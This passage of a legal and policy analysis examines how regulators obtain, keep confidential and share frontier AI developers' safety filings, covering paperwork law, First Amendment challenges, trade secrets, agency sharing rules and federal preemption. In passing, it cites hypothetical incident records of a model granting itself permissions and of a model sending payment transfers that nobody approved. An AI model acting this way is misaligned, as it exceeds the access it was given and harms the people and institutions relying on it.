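The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when a federal agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions within 12 months. The agency must take public comments for 60 days and then send the questions to the White House budget office, which has up to 60 days to decide whether to approve them. If the agency skips this procedure, a company can refuse to answer and use the act as a complete defence against any penalty.

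Agencies therefore have a strong reason to send orders to no more than nine companies at a time. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in 2020, to five companies for its 2024 study of AI partnerships and to seven for its 2025 study of companion chatbots.

A letter to nine frontier laboratories may still count as a request to ten or more, because the budget office's regulations presume that a request to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involves at least that many. If only nine American companies are at the frontier, a letter to all nine goes to the whole industry. The agency could try to rebut the presumption by showing that a tenth company doesn't exist, or argue that the industry is AI software in general, which has thousands of firms. It could also ask each laboratory different questions, or open an investigation into a particular company, since the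 act exempts such investigations. All four approaches are defensible, but a developer that wanted to delay could contest the first two for months.

A federal register would have to go through the same procedure, because a registration form is a set of identical questions. The regulations treat any reporting duty in a general rule as involving ten or more people, however few it covers. The budget office's approval of a form can last three years, but an agency would get the same benefit from a filing duty without a register. The act doesn't bind states, so California and New York can question any number of developers.

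### Publishing and reporting

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When a court uses it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
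| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what a speaker says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | For factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

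Courts once reviewed most factual disclosure duties under *Zauderer*, and most survived. In 2018 the Supreme Court made these duties harder to defend when, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, it refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies now argue that many other subjects are controversial too, and some courts have accepted that argument about the cancer risks of weedkiller and of a chemical found in food.

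A state can only partly avoid the problem by having companies report to officials instead of the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a law requiring large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. The state was going to publish the reports. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made a company "reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank).

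Another ruling from the same court is more worrying for supervisors. California had required online services to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content and to give the attorney general those assessments on request. Although the assessments would remain confidential, the court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, objecting that it made businesses form and express opinions about which content was harmful.

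A year later, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to explain large price increases to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the requirement would survive intermediate scrutiny. Part of the Appeal, a newsletter on the court's decisions, concludes that a duty to report to the government now faces strict scrutiny in the circuit only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

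The rule may not last, because the drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review the case. One of their questions is whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for government reporting requirements (SCOTUSblog, 2026). On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government whether it should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The administration, which dislikes state AI laws, could use its response to argue against a precedent that protects them.

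The first ruling on an AI disclosure law came on March 4, 2026, when federal judge Jesus Bernal refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasons that this information is commercial speech because customers can use it to compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced evidence. xAI appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs after July, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

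None of these rulings concerns the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The risk summaries published under those laws are probably easier to challenge than a list of data sources. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are becoming more wary of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, but a summary of catastrophic risk contains a good deal of judgement. The state's best reply is that a model's success rate on a nerve-agent test is a measurement, and that hardly anyone disputes that nerve agents are dangerous.

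Demanding records that already exist is the safest approach constitutionally, because a developer that hands over its test logs in reply to a subpoena doesn't have to compose a statement or adopt the government's view. Those logs are also what a supervisor most needs. A register doesn't change this, except that a company will find it hard to object to giving its name and address.

### Keeping the secrets

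The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, so a government that destroys one may have to pay for it. The case concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed that the agency would keep such secrets, and the Court held that Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee for data submitted in those years. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted later, because Congress had by then told companies what the agency might do with it.

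A legislature can therefore avoid most of the danger by stating in advance who will read a document and what they may reveal. In any case, an official who reads a safety file and keeps it confidential takes little from the developer. The Oregon case supports this. By the end of 2023, drug makers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and the state had published none of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that the law was an unconstitutional taking, though the drug makers are contesting that part of the decision too.

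xAI has also made a trade-secret claim against AB 2013, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Judge Bernal complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that wants to win such a case will have to identify a real secret and show how the law would expose it.

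*Monsanto* offers little support for a registration regime for AI developers. The company gave up its data to get its pesticides registered, but that registration was effectively a licence to sell, which the Court treated as a benefit Monsanto received in exchange. An AI developer gets no comparable benefit from being listed on a register.

Federal agencies are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone, including a rival or a journalist, request government records. The act's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled against a South Dakota newspaper that wanted to know how much each shop earned from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to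 do the same. Companies no longer have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. An official who reveals a trade secret without legal authority risks dismissal and up to a year in prison.

These rules protect a technical file well, but an incident record less certainly. A log of a model giving itself permissions is embarrassing but not obviously "commercial", so an agency might have to release it unless another exemption applied. Congress could settle the matter with a specific exemption, as California already has for incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of internal-use risk.

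Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion could hamper an investigator who wants to compare this year's file with one from three years ago. This is less of a problem if the provider still has the old version, which signatories of the Code of Practice promise to keep.

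Legal promises of confidentiality don't stop hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The agency found no evidence of theft but warned the companies that their data might have been taken. In 2016, hackers stole unpublished company filings from the SEC's database, and traders profited from them. A collection of unredacted safety files from every frontier developer would attract more capable thieves than either system did.

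Officials can reduce the risk by collecting less. They rarely need a model's weights or its exact training recipe to judge whether a test was sound. They could also read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises, provided they have a right to take notes and copy what they need as evidence. Without that right, they would be like the Federal Reserve examiners who read papers on Amazon's laptops and left with nothing. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the June executive order calls for access to the models themselves to be protected against insider threats as well as outside attacks. A register would add a lot to the risk if it described models in detail, but little if it listed only names and addresses.

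### From a bank examiner to a security agency

Suppose the Ohio bank in the earlier example is a national bank, so its examiner works for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The developer has given the bank a confidential test report showing that the model, when connected to a widely used payments program, found a way to send transfers that nobody had approved. The examiner reads the report and thinks the NSA should know about it.

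She can't forward the report herself, because once it is in her examination file, the OCC treats it as non-public information that only the agency may release. Under the OCC's rules, the Comptroller may share it with another federal agency that needs it for official duties. The NSA has a plausible need, since the June order gave it the job of judging how well frontier models can hack. But the Comptroller may decline, and the NSA has no right to demand the report.

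The OCC's lawyers would then check the report for customers' records. It might contain some if the developer tested the model on real loan files, and the Right to Financial Privacy Act restricts sending individual customers' details to an agency that doesn't supervise banks. The simplest solution is to remove the pages with those details. The lawyers would also want the NSA to agree in writing on who may read the rest. If both agencies were keen and had done this before, the OCC could send the report in a day or two. If they had to negotiate their first agreement, the payments program might stay vulnerable for weeks.

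The NSA could classify its analysis, in which case an examiner without a security clearance would not learn whether the flaw was serious. She could still warn the FDA about an ordinary fault, such as the misread dates in the same example, by describing it without sending any documents. The FDA would have more trouble helping her, because its governing statute generally forbids staff to reveal trade secrets from product filings to anyone outside the health department. She would therefore be unlikely to see what a master file contains about the model's training.

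Other holders of documents face different rules:

| Who holds the document | Other national or EU bodies | State or member-state authorities | Foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | At the Comptroller's discretion | Bank regulators and criminal investigators, at the Comptroller's discretion | At the Comptroller's discretion |
| FTC | Law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality | Law enforcement agencies, on the same terms | Law enforcement agencies, in some consumer protection cases |
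| California's emergency services office, for incident reports | The federal government | "Appropriate state agencies" | Not mentioned |
| European Commission | Bodies involved in applying the Act, under Article 78 | National authorities, under Article 78 | Regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |

Small differences in legal wording can affect who may receive the documents. The FTC can give material to California's attorney general for law enforcement, but OES, the emergency services office that receives developers' filings, is not obviously a law enforcement agency. The phrase "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own, so OES can't rely on it for authority to warn New York. The European Commission may share confidential files with foreign regulators, but the American centre that tests models and its British counterpart are not regulators.

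A developer's consent removes most of these barriers, and an agency could ask for it when it asks for the document. Registration would help only slightly, by giving officials a shared list of model names. The Ohio bank may know the model by a cloud company's product name while the NSA uses the developer's name for it, and a list would help officials notice that they were discussing the same system. But New York's and Illinois's lists don't include models.

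### Federal attempts to displace state filings

State supervisors also worry that the federal government will abolish the filings they rely on. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The attorney general set it up in January. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed possible grounds for the challenges, including that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

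An executive order can't cancel a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the task force with the laws Congress passed to stop states from regulating airlines and most car emissions. The task force has to persuade a judge to block a state law, and it became harder to argue that such a law burdens interstate commerce in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including those raised in other states.

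The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports. In May, before any court had decided the case, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

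Political pressure has worked better than litigation. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate.

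Only Congress can displace the state laws outright, and it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

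The draft would have given a federal supervisor more power than any state has now. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, with oversight from a federal centre funded at $300 million over three years. Someone who cares only that a competent official reads the documents could reasonably accept that trade, although the requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

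In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those areas cover nearly everything that California, New York and Illinois require. Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

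Then Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. State filing duties therefore look fairly safe for now.

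Even a law that preserves stronger state rules could leave state officials without some documents. If Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal office within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be the weaker rule and might be preempted. OES would then depend on the federal office to pass reports on. Registration would not prevent this, though a register itself might survive. The three areas in Section 9(b) don't expressly include lists of names and owners, so under the original bill New York could have kept its register of developers but lost the quarterly summaries it planned to collect through it.
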